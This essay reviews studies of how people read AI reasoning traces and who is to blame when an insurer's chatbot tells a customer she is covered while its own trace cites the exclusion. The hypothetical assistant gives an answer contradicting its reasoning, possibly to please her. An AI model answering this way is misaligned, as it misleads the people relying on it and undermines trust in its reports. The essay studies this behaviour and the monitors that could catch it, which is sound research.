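In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people in the United States solve ten problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with a chatbot's help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer, and a third saw a short summary of the reasoning and the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the chatbot was right half the time, but did not tell participants this.

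Participants described afterwards how they had used the chatbot, and only about a quarter of those who saw any reasoning had used it as a check. Of those who saw full traces, 35.3% mostly took the chatbot's answers, 31.1% followed its reasoning through the problem, and 20.8% worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's. Another 10.4% found the traces too long or confusing, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Among those who saw summaries, 28.6% compared the reasoning with their own.

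Raw traces are also harder to follow than summaries. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of reasoning. Raw traces from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46 on a 5-point scale for how easy each step was to follow, while summaries of the same traces scored 4.54. The raw traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, against 2.87 for the summaries. Fernandes and colleagues found no such difference in workload, perhaps because people who skim a long trace work no harder than people who never see one.

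Even careful readers check different things. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people checked whether the model's initial plan made sense, others checked the key assumptions, and others looked for repetition, which they took as a sign that the model was struggling. Someone who checks only the plan could miss an exclusion clause halfway down. A participant in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) read much of the reasoning but said it "might not be practical to do so in every case". Most participants, though, said they would want to double-check the reasoning when asking for advice for themselves.

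If the insurer hid the trace behind a "show reasoning" button, many customers would probably never press it, judging by how people treat links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people four answers with clickable links and recorded whether they used them. Of these people, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one for every answer. Most experiments on traces avoid this problem by showing everyone the reasoning, so their results describe how people respond when it is already visible.

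### Whether they notice a flaw

Some flaws in written reasoning are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one picture each, with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

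| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

More than two thirds of participants noticed a contradiction, but most did not notice when a step was missing. The format of the reasoning therefore matters in the insurer's case. If the customer reads in a full trace that the policy excludes work commitments, and then reads in the answer that she is covered, she can notice the contradiction. If she sees only a summary that leaves out the exclusion, she has to notice the omission.

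These rates are probably higher than a real customer would achieve. Participants had only one case to consider and were asked directly about errors, whereas the customer is trying to sort out a holiday and nobody asks her to look for mistakes. She may also need some knowledge of insurance to spot the conflict, since the clause might refer to "changes in occupational circumstances" without mentioning leave. Park and colleagues also placed their contradictions within the reasoning or between its steps and its conclusion, which is similar to but not the same as a conflict between a trace and a separate answer.

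Participants also detected errors less often when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" (40.5% of the time) than when the wording was hesitant (50.4%). Their agreement and trust hardly changed.

An answer can be wrong even when the reasoning matches it well. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how well the two matched. The average was 80.6 for full traces and 76.9 for summaries, though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The study included no deliberate mismatches, so it didn't measure how many people would have spotted one.

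### Whether seeing reasoning increases reliance

People tend to trust an AI system slightly more when they can see its reasoning. In the LSAT study, average trust on a 5-point scale was 3.61 among people who saw only answers, 3.83 among those who saw summaries of the reasoning and 3.80 among those who saw full traces. But the people who saw reasoning didn't solve more problems. Those who saw only answers solved 6.18 on average, compared with 6.11 for those who saw summaries and 5.46 for those who saw full traces. All three groups thought they had solved about eight.

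The low score for full traces may partly reflect the model that wrote them. GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues took the traces from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and used GPT-5 for the other two groups. The models did equally well on the ten problems, but they may have differed in style or in the mistakes they made. The comparison between answers and summaries avoids this problem because both came from GPT-5. In that comparison, seeing a summary of the reasoning raised trust and left performance unchanged.

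Reasoning can also lead people to neglect their own knowledge. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and paid them 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Participants decided whether to hire each candidate, saw an AI system's recommendation with no, brief or extensive reasoning, and then made a final decision. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had the candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, participants also learned how well the candidate's personality suited the job, which was the most important factor, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked this information.

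| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | Agreed with the AI when it lacked personality ratings | Gain in accuracy from knowing the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did, but those who saw reasoning reduced their reliance less, and so gained less from their extra knowledge. The effect was only a few percentage points, and it was about the same for brief and extensive reasoning. If the insurer's customer vaguely remembers that travel policies exclude work commitments, she might ignore that memory after reading a tidy explanation of why she is covered. If the reasoning mentions the exclusion, she could instead trust her memory more.

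A display of "thinking" can improve people's impression of a chatbot even if it has nothing to do with how the chatbot reached its answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for advice about a habit and about a difficult feeling. Before the advice appeared, some saw five seconds of "thinking" that promised either empathy or expert guidance, and others saw none. The researchers had generated these statements separately from the advice, and they gave the chatbot the same instructions for writing the advice in every case.

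Promises of empathy raised the chatbot's average rating for warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 on a 7-point scale. Promises of expertise raised its score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Neither significantly changed how competent people thought it was. Some participants were disappointed when the promised empathy was missing from the advice. One said the "thinking" had suggested a much more empathetic and personal answer than the one they got. The mismatch was one of tone and the participant lost nothing by it, but it shows that people can form expectations from displayed reasoning and judge the answer by them.

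### False trust

More trust is only a problem if it leads people to accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured this with what they call false trust, the proportion of the answers someone accepts that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Someone who accepts ten answers, four of them wrong, has a false trust rate of 40%.

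The study had 125 participants, all of whom had finished high school, in five groups of 25. Each participant judged whether an AI model's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following for each answer: the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it.

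| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and explanations make people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and only by about four percentage points.

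Palod and colleagues suggest that the answer-only group did badly because its members knew too little to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but it implies that the other groups learned something useful from the explanations. The groups were also small, with about 200 judgements each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence for showing arguments on both sides than against showing traces.

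False trust can also fall even when people accept just as many wrong answers. It fell in the trace group because people accepted more right answers, which made wrong ones a smaller share of the answers they accepted. The middle column matters more to the insurer's customer, who was given a wrong answer. It suggests that people accept a wrong answer about half the time, with or without a trace.

Participants seem to have been more cautious when they found a trace unhelpful. In 43.5% of judgements, they said the trace had not helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted only 35.6% of the answers in these cases, compared with 86.7% when the trace had helped, and their judgements were more accurate (66.7% against 55.8%). Difficult problems may have produced both muddled traces and wrong answers, which would make a reader's confusion a useful warning. Readers would not get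 that warning from a model that writes clearly while making a mistake.

### When people can see that the reasoning is wrong

People who notice a flaw in the reasoning trust the system less. In the study by Park and colleagues, people who noticed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as people shown reasoning without a planted error (3.23). However, the researchers did not control who noticed, so people who distrusted AI from the start may have looked harder for mistakes.

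Trust also closely followed agreement with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. Park and colleagues conclude that people base their trust on whether they like the outcome, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. "Regardless" goes too far, since the table above shows that contradictions and invented details lowered both agreement and trust. Trust based on liking the outcome is still a concern for the insurer, because the customer hopes to hear that she is covered and has little reason to examine a favorable answer.

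Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested how users respond to errors in a chatbot's reasoning that do not change its answer. They had 68 participants check facts with a chatbot and planted errors in some of its reasoning. In one example, the chatbot correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its reasoning begins by placing Miami in California. Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with incorrect reasoning. A sentence expressing certainty or doubt had a slightly larger effect, as participants accepted 96% of answers when it expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt.

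Several participants said that a mismatch made them uneasy even when the answer seemed right. One wrote that the answer "seemed more right, while reasoning said something else", and became "more wary". But wary participants rarely rejected the answer. Accepting it was sensible for the Miami question, but the insurer's customer would be in trouble if she briefly doubted the answer and cancelled anyway.

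The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to her situation, because some of the explanations it used contained the fact that showed the answer to be wrong. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. When participants noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself, they often asked more questions. One participant, who saw it give two different dates for Tesla's first car, checked the details over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

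In the main experiment, 308 people each received eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. The researchers chose questions about obscure facts, which fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta was wrong on four of the eight questions, and its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
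|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because most people get these questions wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links without explanations were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click.

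Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. According to another explanation, skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but the figures it gave were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

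Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. They also thought the inconsistent explanations justified the answer less well, and 19 wrote that they disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. These results are the best evidence that a visible mismatch can make people rely less on a false answer.

This evidence has two important limits. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions themselves, so the three questions that had them may have differed from the other nine in ways that made their wrong answers less convincing. Also, even with the contradiction in the same short paragraph as the answer, about 70% of people accepted the wrong answer. The average was about 73% when a wrong answer had no explanation, so a contradiction mostly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation. The customer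 would have to find the clause in a separate and probably much longer text.

### From mismatch to blame

Customers who notice the contradiction in time may phone the insurer and lose nothing. Most of those who lose money will be people who never opened the trace or missed the clause when they did. They will probably learn about the contradiction later, perhaps when a complaint exposes the insurer's records. By then they will know that the answer was false, how much it cost them, and which line in the trace to look for.

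A search of research papers posted since June 2025 found no experiment that showed people a reasoning trace contradicting the model's answer and then asked who was at fault. In the closest study, by Shi and colleagues, participants were almost evenly split between blaming the model and blaming the company when a chatbot invented references, but they saw no trace. The possible reactions below are therefore inferences from related studies.

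The customer might conclude that the assistant knew she was not covered. When ordinary people decide whether a statement is a lie, they seem to care most about what the speaker believes, and the trace looks like a record of the assistant's beliefs. Seeing the assistant "think" may also make it seem more like a person. One of Cox and colleagues' participants said the pause to think made the conversation feel "more real and human", and people tend to blame humanlike systems more. A trace could therefore shift some blame to the model. That shift would rest partly on a misunderstanding, because a trace may not show how the model reached its answer, and a mismatch between the two does not prove deceit.

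Someone else might blame the developer for training the model badly. Without the trace, a reader could not rule out that the insurer had forgotten to give the assistant the right policy. The trace shows that the clause was there and that the model found it, so the error looks more like a fault in the model. Some people would blame the developer whatever the trace showed. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), several participants, including people who never used AI or knew little about it, held programmers or developers responsible because they saw them as the cause of anything the technology does. Others may need a more specific reason to blame the developer. A line in the trace such as "the customer will be happier with a yes" would point to training that rewards pleasing answers, unless the insurer's own instructions had asked for them.

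The trace could also count against the insurer, because it shows that someone could have caught the error. Park and colleagues gave the same flawed reasoning to people and to six AI models. The models detected between 70% and 94% of the contradictions, and in a repeated test on a smaller set, they detected all of them. The insurer could have had a second model compare each trace with its answer and pass any conflict to an employee. Some of these alerts would be false, since the models wrongly flagged about 20% of sound reasoning under the main set of instructions. The models were also much worse at finding missing steps. But contradictions are the easiest errors to catch automatically, which makes it harder for the insurer to argue that it could not have prevented the harm.

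This argument works only if the insurer could read the trace. If the developer supplied nothing readable, the insurer can say it had no way to compare the trace with the answer. The customer might reply that the insurer chose a model whose reasoning it couldn't inspect. How people would judge that choice is unknown.

Finally, if the trace was on the customer's screen, people might say she had been warned. Many participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* criticised the person using the AI as well as the AI. They thought users should understand a system's limits, and wondered why the person in the story hadn't stopped or switched to another system. One said, "You can always just walk away." That advice makes sense when a chatbot is obviously behaving badly, but the insurer's assistant gave its wrong answer politely and clearly.

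Calling the trace a warning would also be harsh on the customer, who may have missed a conflict that may seem obvious to someone who later sees the clause next to the false answer. In Park and colleagues' study, 31% of participants missed a contradiction even when asked directly whether there was an error. The customer may judge herself just as harshly. In the LSAT study, people who described themselves as careful planners and checkers when working with AI overestimated their scores more than others did. A customer who skimmed the trace and felt she had checked the answer might later be angry with herself for missing the clause, or with the insurer for making a false answer look so well supported.

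### An experiment to separate these reactions

An experiment could test these inferences by keeping the false answer and the $2,000 loss the same for everyone and varying only the trace's content and who could have read it. Half the participants would see a trace that mentions the exclusion and ends with the conclusion that the customer is not covered. The other half would see a trace of the same length that does not mention the exclusion and ends with the conclusion that she is covered. Everyone would also read the clause, so that both groups know equally well that the answer was wrong.

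The story would also vary who had access to the trace before the customer complained: nobody, only the insurer's staff, or both the staff and the customer. This gives six versions in all. The same four parties should appear in each, because adding a party can change how people judge the others, as it seemed to in the experiments by Carro and Lagnado.

Participants would first rate how much blame the model, the developer, the insurer and the customer each deserve, from 0 to 100, and explain their ratings in their own words. They would then answer questions about whether the assistant knew the customer was not covered, whether it lied, and whether each party should and could have prevented the error. These questions would come after the ratings because asking about knowledge first might suggest the idea to participants. Finally, participants could divide 100 points of fault among the parties,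 so that their answers could be compared with those of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors.

To test whether people blame the developer's training, the researchers could then tell participants more about the fault and ask for the ratings again. Half would learn that the same fault had appeared in other companies' assistants built on the same model. The rest would learn that it had appeared only in this insurer's assistant.

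| Possible reaction | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knew | The two traces, when nobody had access | The contradictory trace increases blame for the model, and more people say it knew or lied |
| The developer trained it badly | A fault at many companies and a fault only at this insurer | Blame for the developer rises more when the fault is widespread |
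| The insurer could have caught the error | Versions with and without access for staff | The contradiction adds more to the insurer's blame when its staff had access |
| The customer had a warning | Versions with and without access for the customer | The contradiction adds more to the customer's blame when she had access |

Separate ratings would allow for more than one of these results, since someone can believe both that the model knew and that the insurer should have checked. If people blamed the insurer more when its staff had access to the trace, whatever the trace contained, they would be reacting to the access itself, perhaps because they expect a company to read whatever it can.

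The experiment would need to be fairly large, because two of the predictions are about whether one difference is bigger than another. With 350 people for each version, or 2,100 in total, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations for either prediction. That is a modest effect, equal to 7.5 points if people's ratings of a party have a standard deviation of about 25 points.

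A follow-up study could tell half the participants that a trace is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. If those participants blamed the model less, people had been treating the trace as evidence of what the model knew. If they blamed it just as much, they may have been blaming it for saying two incompatible things, regardless of its internal process.

With a written story, researchers would still learn only how observers judge the customer. To study customers themselves, they could give participants a small sum of money, let them ask a real assistant about an insurance policy, and take some of the money back if they relied on a false answer. Participants would have to click a button to see the trace, and the researchers would record who did. The researchers could then show everyone the contradiction and ask whom they blame. People who had opened the trace and missed the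 clause might blame themselves more than those who had never looked, even though they had taken more care.

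## Who deserves the blame: arguments from moral philosophy

An experiment can show whom people blame for the false answer, but not whether that person or company deserves it. Some moral philosophers have concluded that when a machine learns for itself, sometimes nobody deserves the blame. On that view, no one may be at fault for the $2,000 the insurer's customer lost.

### When someone deserves blame

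Most accounts of blame set two conditions, control and knowledge. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Ignorance that results from carelessness is no excuse, so an insurer that never tests its assistant can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about the errors.

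Philosophers also distinguish three senses of "responsible". A fault is attributable to someone if it expresses their character or values, as when a man forgets his friend's operation because he cares little about the friend. A person is answerable if others can fairly demand their reasons for what they did, and accountable if others can fairly impose a sanction, from an angry letter to a fine. The table applies the two conditions and the three senses to the insurer's case.

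| | Model | Developer | Insurer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Produced the answer | Chose the training and tests | Chose the instructions, the page and whether to use an assistant | Chose to cancel |
| Knowledge | Had the clause in its working | Knows the model's habits, not the policy | Knows the policy, not the training | Knew why she was cancelling, not that the policy excluded it |
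| Fault expresses values | Doubtful | Yes, if it put pleasing answers before accurate ones | Yes, if it saved money on checks | Hardly |
| Owes reasons | Can supply some, perhaps not the real ones | Yes, about training and testing | Yes, to the customer directly | Only for relying on the answer |
| Open to sanction | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Already bears the loss |

These entries assume that a company can have values. It can at least have priorities, which show in what it spends money on and what it rewards staff for, and it can change them when someone complains. The false answer reflects bad priorities if the insurer cut its testing budget to launch a month early, even if nobody there wished a customer harm, but not if the insurer tested carefully and was unlucky.

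The knowledge criterion is hard to apply because the developer knows how the model tends to go wrong but has never seen the policy, while the insurer wrote the policy but doesn't know how the model was trained. Each can say, with some truth, that it could not have foreseen this particular answer.

### The argument that nobody deserves it

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do and so hands control over from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. According to Matthias, learning machines break this arrangement:

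1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a learning machine does not write its behaviour line by line and cannot fully inspect what it has learned.
3. The machine goes on learning in use, so its behaviour depends partly on surroundings that nobody controls, and it must make mistakes in order to improve.
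4. Often nobody can supervise it, because it is too fast, has more information than its operator, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of harms. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could show that the lift would eventually learn to work well, but could not have predicted or prevented that wait.

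The premise about continued learning fits the lift better than the insurer's assistant. A language model usually stops learning when its training ends, so the insurer can test the same model that its customers will use. But tests cover only a sample of questions, and answers vary with the wording, the instructions and the documents, so nobody can foresee every answer even if the model never changes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) therefore put less weight on learning in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They think that opaque systems and long chains of contributors can produce similar gaps, and that bureaucracies did so before AI.

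The premise about supervision is even weaker. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, so requiring one to check its work would defeat its purpose. An insurer, by contrast, employs people to read policies and could pass questions about cover to them. That would cost money, and Matthias counts economic reasons among those that make supervision impossible. But declining to pay for supervision is a decision, and others can ask whether it was reasonable.

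Insurers can also do without the assistant, since they told customers what their policies covered long before chatbots existed. Matthias has in mind machines that are harder to do without, such as those used in planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis.

### What the companies could foresee

If the control premise requires a company to be able to foresee and prevent each particular error, nobody had control over the false answer. But people do not apply that standard to negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. A driver who texts while driving is to blame for hitting a cyclist, even though he did not know which cyclist he would hit.

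Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant answers 100,000 questions about cover each year and gets 500 wrong. A second model that compares each reasoning trace with its answer would catch 350 of the errors, at little cost. If the insurer doesn't use this check, it can know that it will mislead several hundred customers, though not which ones.

Matthias considers this reply in a footnote. He says that knowing how often a machine errs does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. That is fair for the 150 errors that the check would have missed, but it does not excuse the other 350, which the insurer could have prevented without predicting any of them. The customer's error was probably one of the 350, because her trace contradicted her answer and such a check is good at finding that kind of error.

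In another footnote, he concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". For the customer it is close to the main point, because she complains that the insurer put an unreliable assistant in front of her and let her rely on it.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees with pessimists who would halt AI systems and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume that it exists. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr attributes to Tigard and to Köhler and colleagues the related objection that some of the standard examples are better understood as accidents, for which we should not expect to hold anyone responsible. In other examples, the company could have tested more or the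 driver could have paid attention. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many agents responsible for the same harm. This describes the insurer's case well if the developer rewarded agreeable answers and the insurer skipped its tests.

Whether an error was an accident depends on how much care was reasonable. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. A bridge can collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept AI if its makers keep the risk of failure as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it needs to prove, because people disagree about what reasonable care means for AI.

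They have a point, because engineers have building codes, while insurers have no agreed limit on how many answers in 100,000 may be wrong. Still, an insurer that ran no tests would fail any plausible standard. Matthias's gap is smaller but remains for errors that occur despite reasonable care. In a larger set of cases, nobody can yet say whether the care was reasonable.

### Gaps that remain when someone is to blame

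Suppose the insurer admits it was careless and pays the customer $2,000. She asks why the assistant told her she was covered, and the employee doesn't know. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in moral accountability, meaning that people become less able to explain their conduct to one another. It is separate from the culpability gap that Matthias describes, so admitting fault does not close it. A reasoning trace might help, but only if it reflects what produced the answer.

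Public bodies have a further duty to explain themselves. If a benefits office used the same model to tell people what they could claim, citizens would be entitled to question the office about its decisions. But the people who understood the system might work for a private supplier that refused to discuss it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in public accountability and cite accounts of American welfare contractors who could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes.

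The remaining gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote good outcomes. It arises before anything goes wrong, when people don't realise they have this duty or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The insurer's product manager might think that accuracy is the developer's job, while the developer assumes that its clients test the model on their own documents. If both sincerely believe this, neither feels negligent, and nobody tests whether the assistant applies exclusions correctly. An observer could still blame them for not asking each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that people who can regularly excuse themselves from blame have less reason to be careful in future.

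### Wanting someone to punish

Even if careless companies deserve blame, they may not deserve punishment. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer to punish and want the punishment to match what the wrongdoer deserves. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. But robots lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, a situation Danaher calls a retribution gap.

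Danaher thinks the law can handle compensation more easily than retribution. It can impose strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault, or pay victims from an insurance fund, but no such rule can make a person deserve to suffer. He also sets a high threshold for retributive blame: intention, recklessness or gross negligence. The insurer that skipped a cheap check may have been only ordinarily negligent, so the negligence reply works better against Matthias than against Danaher.

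Danaher sees some merit in making managers legally responsible for their machines, as military commanders are for their troops. If the rule were clear in advance, it would be fairer to hold a manager responsible for releasing a dangerous system. But Danaher points to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for his troops' war crimes in the Philippines although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A strict rule can punish people who do not deserve it, and it could also discourage useful machines, such as cars that crash less often than human drivers. A more lenient rule may still leave harms for which no one can fairly be punished.

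A strict retributivist might see no problem, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but he fears that people who still want to punish someone may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in a legal system that finds no culprit. The danger is probably small when a traveller loses $2,000 and mainly wants the money back, but it would be greater if a chatbot's false medical advice killed a child.

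Someone can also take responsibility without being at fault. Writing about medical AI, Nyholm and Lang propose that the parties involved voluntarily accept some moral responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. A careful insurer could do this by apologising and honouring the assistant's answer. In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome, because a machine can sometimes spare people the burden of a tragic choice. The choice here was not tragic, because the correct answer was in the policy and the assistant gave a wrong one.

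### Many hands and the nearest human

Large organisations can make it hard to find anyone at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci credit Thompson and Bovens with identifying this as "the problem of many hands". Suppose the insurer's complaints desk heard from three customers who had received wrong answers but had no way to alert the web team. The web team had removed links to the policy clauses because they slowed the page down. The developer had warned on the ninth page of its release notes that the new model was more agreeable, but nobody at the insurer had read that far. Each lapse is minor, and it might be unfair to blame any one of these people for the whole loss.

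It would be fair to blame the insurer, because a company that gives its complaints desk no way to reach its web team has organised itself badly and could have done otherwise. People may also want an individual to blame, but that doesn't show that any individual is at fault. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks fined.

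In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame can land on the nearest human when such barriers keep it from the people with more control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

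Elish's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early headlines blamed on human error. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. They had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, and inferring it from another tank misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

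Something similar happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The car's software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Löhr reports that the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The driver may well have been at fault, but Elish questions whether anyone can watch a car drive itself for hours and then take over in an instant.

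The insurer's customer is also the nearest human, but how well the idea fits her depends on what she could see. If she saw only the answer, she resembles the technicians who operated the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had. Elish uses the case as a counterexample, because the technicians had no sign of the fault and the manufacturer got the blame. If the trace was on the customer's screen, she is more like the operators at Three Mile Island, who had signs of trouble that were hard to interpret. The insurer decided how to display the trace, so a badly designed page would be a reason to shift some of the blame from her to the insurer.

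An employee could be in a worse position if the insurer hired him to approve the assistant's answers, one every five seconds. The insurer could then claim that a human checks everything, and the employee would take the blame for errors he had no time to find. In the research on manual mode, people likewise blamed someone more for having a theoretical power to intervene.

Elish adds the practical concern that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A customer who thinks she should have read the policy might never complain, and the insurer would then have less reason to fix its assistant.

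### Who stands behind a chatbot's statement

A false answer differs from a stranded lift because it looks like something a person has asserted. People who assert something commit themselves to its truth, so the listener can ask for their reasons and complain if it is false. Löhr stresses that speakers owe this duty to their listeners in particular. Someone who tells a neighbour that the bank opens on Sundays owes that neighbour, not the public at large, a good reason for saying so. The insurer's customer can therefore ask who owed her the truth, as well as who was careless.

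The model may not deserve blame if it cannot assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025) argues that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A language model fresh from its initial training does not meet the first condition. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but people still cannot sanction the model. Their reason, which Löhr quotes, is that a person who asserts falsehoods loses credibility and is worse off for it, while nothing is good or bad for a system without interests of its own.

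On the usual view that lying requires an assertion, such a model cannot lie either, though most of Kneer's participants said a robot receptionist had lied. Many philosophers prefer the term "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt defined as speech without concern for the truth. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains that a liar, by contrast, must care about the truth enough to hide it. Bullshit is close to the "indifferent lie" that Kneer discusses. Calling an output bullshit doesn't identify anyone to blame. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats chatbot conversations as make-believe. On his view, the outputs are literally meaningless, but people can still learn from them, somewhat as they learn from a scientific instrument. A customer misled by a chatbot could then ask who deployed it, just as they could ask who installed a faulty gauge.

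There are also reasons to think that chatbots make assertions. People ask them questions, act on the replies and challenge them when they are wrong. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds merit in both views and looks for a middle position, which Löhr describes as "proto-assertion".

Another possibility is the proxy view, on which a person or company made the false statement about cover through the chatbot, as it might through a spokesman. Green and Michel, whom Löhr quotes, attribute such statements to the engineers who designed the system. That is implausible here because the developer's engineers have never heard of the customer's policy. The insurer is a more plausible candidate, because it wrote the contract, invited customers to ask about it, and put the answer on its own website under its own name.

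The proxy view can apply even though nobody at the insurer approved the assistant's sentence, because companies often speak through people whose words they have not approved. If a clerk misreads the policy and tells a customer that she is covered, the customer can reasonably take this as the insurer's answer. The insurer has approved the clerk's role, though not the particular answer. A German court took a similar view in May 2026 when, according to CMS, it attributed a chatbot's false claims about doctors' titles to the clinic that used it.

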